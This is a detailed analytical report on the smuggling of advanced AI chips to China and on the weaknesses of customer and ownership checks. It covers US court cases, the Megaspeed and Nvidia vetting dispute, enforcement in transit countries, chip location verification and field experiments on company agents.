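The buyer in Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors announced in December 2025, was an American company, Hao Global. Alan Hao Hsu founded it near Houston in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024, Covering Katy reports. It then operated out of a vacant office suite with a fake address and, over about eight months, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of advanced chips from a supplier in North Carolina. CyberScoop, citing court documents, puts the number at more than 7,000 H100s and H200s.

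Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

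A sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export, so the supplier needed no licence and had no foreign address to screen. But the buyer was a ten-year-old company with no trading history placing orders worth 160 million dollars, and a visit to its office would have raised doubts at once. Its bank could also see where the money came from.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation, and The Wire China reports both pleaded not guilty. Fanyue Gong owns a technology company in New York. His alleged accomplices bought chips through straw purchasers, who told sellers the goods were for American customers or countries that needed no licence. Workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. Benlin Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips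 and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

In a Florida case, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States. EconoTimes reports that the alleged buyer was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

American shell buyers could also exploit the November 2026 chip rule's exemption for customers with a US headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers the company that takes final delivery of the chips or uses them, so a dormant Texas company could try to claim it by posing as the user of servers in Johor. The exporter would have to report the sale, which would at least give officials a name to investigate.

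### A sale that fell through

In the third case the checks appear to have worked. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company in October 2023, for about 170 million dollars, in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other country with heightened export requirements.

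The seller had asked for details of the company, its customers and its revenue. Matthew Kelly passed on the request in a group chat in June 2023, and English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." The seller accepted the order and, in January 2024, took a part payment of more than 20 million dollars.

That month English asked the seller to copy Kelly and a third man, Stanley Yi Zheng, on emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February the chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. The sale never went through. An order for 500 servers under a second Thai name, with another signed certificate, also failed that spring.

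The seller learned more from a list of email addresses than from the signed certificate and large deposit it had. The chip maker had no contract with the Thai company but still made its own enquiries two steps down the chain. Prosecutors filed complaints against all three men in March 2026, and the accusations remain unproven.

| | Super Micro | Operation Gatekeeper | 750 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
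| Company used as buyer | Unnamed | Hao Global; other straw buyers alleged | Two unnamed companies |
| Where | Southeast Asia | Texas | Thailand |
| Who asked about the buyer | Super Micro's compliance staff, then the Commerce Department | Nobody, in the published account | The seller, then the chip maker |
| False statement | The buyer was the end user | Papers misdescribed the goods and recipients | The servers were not destined for China |
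| What exposed it | Cameras filmed preparations for an inspection; original lead not announced | Agents detained goods; original lead not announced | An email list and a failed end-user check; start of the criminal case not announced |
| Guilty pleas | Sun | Hsu and Hao Global | None announced with the charges |

None of the three official accounts mentions anyone asking who owned the buyer. The questions were about the buyer's business, its premises or the location of the servers. These cases show that sellers relied on other checks and that false documents got past several of them, but they can't show whether a beneficial ownership check would have worked.

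### The schemes that never reach court

Court cases are a biased sample, because they include only the schemes that investigators found. Imagine 100 smuggling schemes, of which 60 are careless and 40 careful. If investigators catch a third of the careless ones and a twentieth of the careful ones, the courts see 20 careless schemes and 2 careful ones:

20 ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 91 per cent

Six in ten smugglers are careless, but a reader of the court records would conclude that nine in ten are. Fake addresses and incriminating group chats may be common in indictments partly because they help investigators catch people.

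The cases also over-represent people within reach of American police. Hsu, Gong, Yuan, English and Kelly all lived or worked in the United States, and police arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Prosecutors would have fewer people to arrest and fewer phones to search if a scheme were run entirely from Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur.

Court records also rarely show successful checks, because a seller that distrusts a buyer usually declines the order and no court case follows. The 750-server case is an exception. Court records therefore can't give a failure rate for customer checks, since nobody has counted the smugglers who got through or those whom sellers turned away.

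The published cases are not fully settled. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases by December 2026, with some guilty pleas and judgments, but one ruling excluded key evidence.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

The countries that the goods pass through have little obligation to enforce American law. Singapore has treated the diversion of servers as fraud, and in 2025 it charged three men with deceiving the suppliers about where the servers would end up. This lets Singapore punish a lie told on its territory without adopting American policy towards China. But a fraud charge requires someone who was deceived, so it would be harder to bring if the supplier's own managers had helped to plan the diversion, as prosecutors allege in a New York case.

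Malaysia went further by requiring a permit for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. The permit gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a mislabelled crate, and they stopped at least two in 2026. It does not affect chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre and serve Chinese customers over the internet.

Malaysia has a good commercial reason to cooperate. Its data-centre industry needs a steady supply of American chips, and that industry is probably worth much more than a smuggler's margin. Kyrgyzstan had no comparable industry to protect when it became a route for European goods to Russia. But cooperating would also mean doing customs work on another country's behalf, losing transit trade and possible friction with China, Malaysia's neighbour and a large customer.

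BIS put Singapore and Malaysia on its list of five countries with a high risk of diversion despite their cooperation. Singapore had prosecuted and Malaysia had introduced its permit well before November 2026. The day after the announcement, Singapore's ministries said only that they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Other governments may conclude that public seizures and trials mainly draw attention to a problem. But BIS also threatens to put foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List, so a government that ignored the trade could expose its own firms to harsher restrictions.

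Taiwan's position is different because its companies build many of the servers. After raids in June 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the defendants include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to forge documents.

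Taiwan has its own security reasons to keep advanced chips from China, and its manufacturers depend on American designs and customers. Prosecuting protects that relationship, but it also exposes employees of the companies Taiwan relies on. Taiwan is not among the five countries on the American list, though this may be more because of its place in the supply chain than because of the indictment.

### More staff and money

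*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) complains that BIS polices the trade with a fraction of the money. The case dates suggest that investigations are often slow. Prosecutors charged the three men in the 750-server case 29 months after the order. In October 2026 they arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, over servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The exports allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026), so the arrest came at least 21 months after the last of them, and any chips that reached China could have been running in the meantime.

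More investigators could shorten these delays, and the sums involved are small beside the trade. CNAS's proposed programme of 5,000 random inspections a year would cost under 12 million dollars, less than half of one per cent of what the Southeast Asian buyer allegedly paid Super Micro. But that comes to only 2,400 dollars an inspection:

12,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2,400

This might pay for an inspector to visit and count boxes, but the replicas were built to pass that kind of check. More staff in Washington also cannot arrest a suspect who stays in Taiwan.

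### Audits that replicas cannot pass

An inspector could defeat the alleged trick by switching the servers on and checking the chips instead of relying on stickers. Software can read each chip's identity, which the inspector can compare with the maker's records, and a short calculation can confirm that the chip works. An unannounced visit by an auditor from outside the sales chain would also help, since the suspects in New York allegedly had time to prepare and a say in who came.

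Poor inspections weaken the statistics as well. CNAS's figure of 229 clean inspections assumes that an inspector always notices a missing chip. If 1 per cent of chips are missing and replicas fool the inspector half the time, each random inspection has only a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the loss:

0.995⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

BIS would then need 460 clean inspections for the same 90 per cent confidence. If replicas always fool the inspector, no number is enough.

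Powering up the servers takes more work than counting them, and a warehouse may not have suitable electricity or cooling. If it doesn't, that is a reason to ask the buyer why it has kept 2,107 expensive servers in boxes for months.

### Chips that report their location

The third remedy would build part of the audit into the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that advanced chips must have a way to verify their location before they can be exported. In one method, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and returns it, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

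Suppose the trusted computer is in Singapore. A chip across the strait in Johor could reply within a millisecond or two. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least:

(2 × 2,600) ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot appear to be in Johor unless someone extracts its key. A replica has no key, so it could not reply. The check would also have been quicker than an inspection, because it could have raised an alarm soon after the first servers failed to respond from where their buyer claimed to keep them.

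A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China behind a blocked connection, or it may be broken, in storage or awaiting installation. The seller would need a deadline after which a missing reply counts as a warning, and the power to withhold further shipments until the buyer explains. A slow reply is ambiguous too, because congested networks also cause delays.

A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Malaysian operator rents chips in Johor to engineers in Shenzhen, every chip is where its owner says it is. Even a perfect location check would therefore miss offshore rental, which by ChinaTalk's median estimates supplies much more computing power than smuggling.

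## Companies that moved, split or re-formed

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Johor, but not whether its owner is a new business or an old one under a new name. To find out, a seller or official has to trace people, money and customers from one company to the next. In three cases involving Chinese server makers and a Singapore cloud company, BIS took from two years to more than five to add the related company to its list.

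### Nettrix and the Inspur subsidiaries

BIS put Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, on the Entity List in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, about six months after the listing, former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, a little over five years after it was founded.

Nettrix's clean record helped it most before October 2022, when it could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence and Sugon could not. The United States then restricted those chips for every buyer in China, which left Nettrix with an advantage only in buying less powerful chips and ordinary server parts.

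Leaving a listed company to start a competitor is lawful, but it becomes evasion if the new company buys on behalf of the old one. The executives' careers were public, so the slow response probably had more to do with deciding what the connection meant than with finding it. When controls apply to companies listed by name, officials must build a separate case against each new company.

Inspur, another large Chinese server maker, did not need a new company to keep buying American technology. BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring such technology for China's military, but listed six of its subsidiaries only in March 2025. For those two years the subsidiaries could still buy in their own names. Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* explains that the Entity List had long not covered companies it did not name, whatever their connection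 to a listed one.

Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, is still not on the Entity List. It sold equipment to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres even if it were in force, because it applies only to companies outside the United States. A seller can still refuse a customer that the law allows it to supply. Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to supply Aivres and had not yet finished vetting the company, more than three years after BIS listed Inspur.

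### How 7Road International became Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company that also sold cloud computing. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold the subsidiary, then called 7Road International, five months after the Biden administration imposed chip controls, which puts the sale in about March 2023. The buyer was Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 her company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean.

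On paper, two sales in eight months moved the business from a Chinese group to a Singaporean individual. The second sale took place in the month the headquarters test came into force. The timing may be a coincidence, but the sale could have changed the test's result. Huang was a Hong Kong resident, and the export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If she ran her holding company from there, Megaspeed would have needed a licence for advanced chips for as long as she owned it.

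Megaspeed's management changed less than its ownership. The company listed Huang as managing director for its first eight months and then removed her from the role, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. This was at about the time of the second sale. But when American agents visited the company in June 2025, they interviewed her as its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as the then chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers". Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

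A seller that looked up Megaspeed's owner in 2024 would have found Tan. When The Straits Times visited his address, a family member said he did not live there and was believed to be in China. Most of the other businesses he had started since 1996 no longer existed, and Megaspeed's office showed no signs of activity. A seller could have discovered much of this in an afternoon. None of this proves that Tan held the shares for somebody else, since Huang could have run Megaspeed without owning any of it.

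Sources differ on how closely 7Road was tied to the Chinese state. Senator Cotton's office (2025) described it to the Secretary of Commerce as owned by the Chinese government. The New York Times refers only to ties with state-backed investors. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) refers only to corporate records that connect Megaspeed with past Chinese state investment. Past state investment in a former parent is much weaker evidence than present state control. C4ADS, which traced Megaspeed's network of ultimate beneficial owners, says only that they "may have ties" to China.

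### Nvidia's checks

In three years Megaspeed went from an inactive gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, and more than half of them were from the Blackwell series.

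Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a proper customer in 2023. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that customers in China had decided an offshore shell company would help them get round the controls. If so, Nvidia was vetting a company whose owners had designed it to pass its checks. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned entities were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives hesitate.

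Nvidia has publicly defended itself by citing its own inspections. In October 2025 it told CNBC that its staff had again visited several Megaspeed sites and found "a small commercial cloud", and that it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records of sales to the company, so the request may have influenced the decision more than Nvidia's own inquiries did.

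A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had deployed, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling uses an Nvidia count that was about 50,000 short of the number imported, and chips in storage could explain part of that difference. In late 2024 BIS inspectors found servers at a Malaysian site still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running, according to Tom's Hardware. The servers might have been waiting for electricity or cooling, but the same article also reports a lack of engineering staff, which is harder to explain innocently.

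Jensen Huang's own contact with the customer also matters for judging these checks. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that he had a close relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He called his dealings with Megaspeed normal. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* alleges that their rapport made it easier to ship at least $7.5 billion worth of chips. That figure exceeds Megaspeed's recorded imports, so it presumably includes other sales.

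No court has tested that allegation. But compliance staff would find it hard to turn away a customer who is close to their chief executive, even if he never mentions the account to them. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that insiders tried to get shipments released after the compliance team had held them. A customer check is more credible if the person who can stop the order does not report to anyone with a stake in the sale.

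### Separate investigations in Washington and Singapore

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs opened their own in February 2025, over suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the American interest about four months later, on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to inspect the company.

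American officials and Singapore's police needed each other's help. The Americans could demand records from Nvidia, while the police could question Alice Huang and hold her passport. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market, so the police had little to examine except declarations. Since July 2025 the police have asked several times for American help in getting information from Super Micro, and the ministry says they have received little.

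In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so Chinese control of Megaspeed would not in itself be an offence there.

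BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not have to find that any of them had diverted chips, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by then. The company denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

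The entry lists 7Road International as another name for Megaspeed, so a seller searching for the old name will also find the new one. BIS also named Megaspeed affiliates such as Speedmatrix and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS had to name each affiliate to cover it because the Affiliates Rule was suspended.

| Company | Starting point | When BIS listed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettrix | Former Sugon executives found it, about the end of 2019 | March 2025 | About 63 months |
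| Six Inspur subsidiaries | BIS lists their parent, March 2023 | March 2025 | 24 months |
| Megaspeed | 7Road sells it, about March 2023 | November 2026 | About 44 months |

The delays have different causes. The Inspur subsidiaries already existed, and BIS knew their parent. In Megaspeed's case, 17 of the 44 months came after American agents had inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia's refusal to sell also came 17 months before the listing. A risk-based listing needs far less proof than a prosecution, so BIS could probably have acted sooner.

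### Alibaba's deposits

Megaspeed's customers may matter more under the new rules than its owners, who have received most of the attention. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, in which contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware totalled 13.3 billion dollars, nearly three times the value of Megaspeed's recorded imports. But the same servers may appear more than once, because the records mix equipment orders with customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans.

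Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of 2.12 billion dollars for 615 computing systems, and another is an order worth 1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips:

2,120,000,000 ÷ 615 ≈ 3.45 million dollars per system

1,520,000,000 ÷ 440 ≈ 3.45 million dollars per system

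At that price, each system is probably a full rack. If a rack holds 72 chips, 440 racks hold 31,680 chips, about 95 times the number of B200s needed to exceed the BIS threshold for remote access.

Both entries amended an existing agreement under which customers use chips in overseas data centres. The records do not identify the end users or show any hardware reaching China. Renting such capacity was often lawful at the time, but selling the chips to a Chinese-headquartered company required a licence. The arrangement's legality could therefore depend on whether Megaspeed bought the racks for itself and rented them out, or bought them for Alibaba. A deposit for an exact number of systems fits either account, since cloud companies often ask for money before they buy equipment. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of American restrictions.

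Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), citing Bloomberg, describes inquiries into whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without licences and whether it is a Chinese company in practice. The second question may matter less for future sales, because section 744.24 depends on where a data centre's tenants are headquartered, regardless of who owns it. An auditor who asked Megaspeed for its largest advance payments would have found Apex, which a search of the share register would have missed.

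### Manus and the government it left behind

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as research. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 with Chinese investors, including Tencent. When Manus became famous in March 2025, its co-founder Ji Yichao said it ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, where most of the Manus team then worked.

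The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and about 40 of its main technical staff to Singapore and dismissed most of its other staff in China. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no Chinese ownership after the deal and would stop operating in China.

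Manus kept its founders, core engineers, product and code, so it had more continuity than Megaspeed. But it moved openly, and its buyer, Meta, knew where it came from. It also gave up most of its Chinese staff and, under the Meta deal, its Chinese shareholders, which a company moving only on paper would have kept. This looks like an honest relocation, although the earlier use of Claude from China is a separate matter. Anthropic introduced its ownership limit for customers only in September 2025, after the headquarters had moved.

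The Chinese government then tried to stop the sale. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

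That took about four months from Meta's announcement, compared with 44 months for BIS to list Megaspeed. The comparison is uneven because Manus had hidden nothing and the founders were within reach of the police. Still, the case suggests that moving a headquarters to Singapore may not end a government's power over the people who run the company. This is awkward for American officials, because a company may honestly pass the headquarters test while Beijing can still put pressure on its managers.

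### New companies in the Russia trade

Far more companies moved or re-formed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Türkiye, the national union of chambers of commerce recorded about 1,360 new companies with Russian partners in 2022, up from fewer than 200 the year before. Some were set up to get around sanctions. Many others belonged to people who had left because of the war, or whose foreign customers could no longer pay a Russian company.

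*The countries of Central Asia* (Seiitbek, Savva and Rakhimbekov, 2023), a report for the human rights organisation Freedom for Eurasia, found law firms and consultants in Russia, Central Asia and the West selling services to move Russian businesses to neighbouring countries. The report treats these services as part of sanctions evasion, but an adviser can register a company in Kazakhstan for a software developer as well as for a trader in banned electronics.

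The goods a company trades are more revealing. In March 2022 the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's customs union with some of its neighbours, waived import duties on goods that included electronic components. Seiitbek and colleagues argue that this made essential goods easier to re-export to Russian industry. A new firm in Bishkek that imports these components and sells them all to Russia is using the waiver in this way, whoever founded it.

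In *Illuminating the Role of Third-Country Jurisdictions in Sanctions Evasion and Avoidance (SEA)*, O’Shea, Allison and colleagues (2023) examined 13 countries, including Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, over the first year of the war. They conclude that a country is more likely to become involved in sanctions evasion or avoidance if people can easily set up anonymous or nominee companies and find professional advisers there. Banking, transport links and the freedom of Russians to live and do business there also matter.

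This was a scoping study based largely on press reports and other public material, and all the countries it covered had substantial links to Russia, so it lists plausible causes but does not measure how much each contributes. It recommends regulating the sectors that help with evasion, such as company agents and shipping firms, as well as putting pressure on governments. Regulating company agents makes sense for newly formed companies, because one agent may register dozens of them and hold records that connect them.

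American officials have used a company's age as a warning sign. In May 2023 BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, advised extra care with new customers for high-priority electronics. They suggested checking whether a company in a country outside the sanctions coalition was founded after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and whether its premises and website looked genuine. Date of incorporation alone would not have drawn attention to Megaspeed or to Hao Global, a Texas company founded ten years before its first chip order. Smugglers can also buy or revive an old company, so a sudden change in a company's purchases is probably a better warning sign than its age.

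In June 2024, BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, all of them used by many shell companies. Sellers then needed a licence to supply anyone at those addresses. A trader could no longer escape the list by registering a new company in the same office, but it could still rent another office. Honest businesses at a listed address faced the same restriction.

### Founders' nationality

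Because so many of these cases involve Chinese or Russian founders, a seller may be tempted to treat nationality as proof of who controls a company. An invented example shows why this works badly. Suppose that 1,000 companies with Russian founders open in Türkiye in a year, and 50 of them buy for barred users. A seller that refuses all 1,000 will be wrong about 950 of them. Suppose it instead looks for companies with no history in electronics whose first large order is for restricted components, and that 40 of the 50 fronts and 19 of the honest companies fit that description:

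40 ÷ (40 + 19) ≈ 68 per cent

The seller misses ten fronts, but about two-thirds of its suspicions are correct, compared with one in twenty under the nationality rule.

Checking an owner's nationality can also give false reassurance. After November 2023 Megaspeed's registered owner was a Singaporean, so a passport check would have made the company look safer just when it had become harder to tell who really managed it. The legal tests do not depend on citizenship either. The headquarters test classifies a company by where it is run, so a company that a Chinese citizen runs from California counts as American.

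A nationality rule would also remove much of the reason to relocate honestly. If Manus's founders had closed their Chinese offices and replaced their Chinese investors, and American suppliers had still turned them away because of where they were born, other founders would have had little reason to do the same.

The travel ban on Manus's founders supports the argument that Beijing can put pressure on its citizens abroad, though the ban worked because the founders were in China. Family, property or a large staff in China would also give officials some influence, and a foreign owner with a factory in Shenzhen is exposed in much the same way. Sellers can ask about these ties and about who can dismiss the chief executive.

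### Which signs of continuity were informative

| Sign | Where it appeared | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | Sugon executives founded Nettrix; Alice Huang ran Megaspeed after her company sold it | People change jobs, and founders often stay on after a sale |
| Premises | Megaspeed's quiet office; shell companies at the same Hong Kong addresses | Small companies use shared offices |
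| Funding | Apex's deposits with Megaspeed; transfers from China to Hao Global | Customers pay in advance |
| Customers | Alibaba's subsidiary at Megaspeed | Renting to Chinese companies was often lawful |
| Code | Manus kept its product when it moved | Any company that relocates does the same |

A company's senior staff were the most useful sign a seller could check from outside. Nettrix was linked to Sugon through its founders, and the same person ran Megaspeed before and after it changed owners. Neither fact showed what either company was doing with American technology, but both were good reasons to ask.

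A company's premises were a better guide to whether it had a real business than to who was behind it. An empty office in Collyer Quay could belong to a front for a Chinese buyer, a failed start-up or an inactive holding company. But an empty office combined with billions of dollars in orders should have stopped a sale.

Funding and customers came closest to showing who would benefit from the chips. A customer that pays more than 2 billion dollars in advance has a far greater interest in a data centre than a registered owner with a shell company does. A false lease costs very little to produce, but an advance payment requires somebody to send real money through a bank. The bank and the operator can see these payments, but the chip maker normally can't.

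Code contributed little evidence of continuity. It has no obvious role in a business that buys and rents out hardware, and Manus's continuity was public. Code might matter more to a model provider that sees an unusual pattern of requests stop on a closed account and resume on a new one, though two unrelated customers running the same open-source program could produce the same pattern.

These judgements benefit from hindsight. Nobody has counted how many honest companies also have a quiet office, a large Chinese customer or former employees of a listed firm, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. A seller could still reduce the risk with little effort by asking which customers had paid for the capacity, and from which bank accounts, before any large shipment.

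## Field experiments and register audits on finding the real owner

Megaspeed and the court cases show that customer checks can fail, but not how often. Field experiments can estimate the rate by sending similar requests to thousands of firms, changing a detail at random and recording what each firm asks for. The largest experiments tested banks and company agents, which set up companies for clients. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, both should find out who really owns a company. Cloud companies and AI providers have weaker duties, so these results indicate how firms check customers even where the obligation is clear.

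### Emails to company agents in 182 countries

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants who each wanted to set up a company. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. They gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and limited liability, and asked which identity documents the agent would need.

In the standard version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden. Other agents received a randomly chosen version that differed in one respect. The consultant might come from a country known for corruption and work in government procurement, or might work for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the FATF rule on identifying customers, with or without the penalties for breaking it, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

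The researchers counted an agent as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar photo document. Of all replies, 48 per cent offered a company without requiring a certified copy, and 22 per cent offered one without any identification. Replies include refusals, so the share among actual offers is higher. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give the numbers for that calculation. Agents offered a company with no identification in 616 replies and asked for some in 1,418:

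616 ÷ (616 + 1,418) ≈ 30 per cent

The next table shows how the random changes affected agents in the international sample, which includes few Americans.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Replies | No identification required, share of emails | Certified copy required, share of emails | Certified copy required, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,118 | 616 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
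| Mentions the FATF rule | 391 | 201 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 33% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 383 | 193 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 32% |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 191 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 199 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 178 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |

Telling agents about the rule made no significant difference, so ignorance of it does not explain the failures. In a separate American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut the share of emails that drew an offer without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. American agents apparently worried more about their own tax authority than agents elsewhere did about FATF, which has no power to fine them.

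The offer of money had a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. Fewer agents asked for certified copies, but fewer also agreed to act without any identification, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The money may have led agents to accept laxer paperwork, but there is no sign that it made them more willing to provide anonymity.

In the corruption test, the share of replies that demanded certified documents barely changed for the riskier customer, from 34 to 33 per cent. *Global Shell Games* reports that agents who replied to this customer were less likely to demand them, but most of the fall it reports comes from agents who did not answer. Even so, the agents who replied did not make the closer checks that FATF's guidance calls for on such a customer.

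About half of the international emails and 77 per cent of the American ones got no reply. If agents had stayed silent because they were suspicious, the study would have understated how well the system works. To test this, the researchers wrote to the silent agents again under another name and asked only whether the firm was still in business. More than nine in ten ignored that email too, so few of them can have been screening out a risky customer.

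### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, 25.2 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries to get one offer without identification. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article on the experiment, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) likewise found that agents in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were the least compliant.

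American agents seldom answered foreigners. Of those in the American sample who did reply, 41.5 per cent asked for no identification, and only 10 replies met the full standard. The United States does not license company agents, whereas several places that regulate them had near-perfect records. Poorer countries also did better than rich ones, so cost is an unlikely excuse for lax checks.

No agent in the United Arab Emirates, the Cayman Islands or Jersey offered a company without identification, and Malaysia came close behind. These are encouraging results for places through which chips and money often pass, but some of the national samples were small. If 11 per cent of a country's agents would make such an offer, 25 approaches would still miss all of them about one time in twenty:

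0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05

An agent's file does not help an outsider either. A passport copy held in a Jersey office lets the police find the owner later, but a server maker in California cannot see it. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) still criticises the three Crown Dependencies, which include Jersey, for providing cover to people who move illicit money.

Findley and colleagues compared the experiment's results with a database of financial rules in 61 jurisdictions and found that compliance tended to be better where written law was stricter. They call the relationship relatively strong, but its r² of 0.17 means that differences in the rules account for only about a sixth of the differences in compliance.

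The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. Agents made offers without requiring identification in response to 10 per cent of emails, up from 8.7 per cent. Demands for certified copies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative because they had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time and some of the original firms had closed. The results are weak evidence that agents got worse, but they make a large improvement unlikely.

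### Twelve companies in search of a bank account

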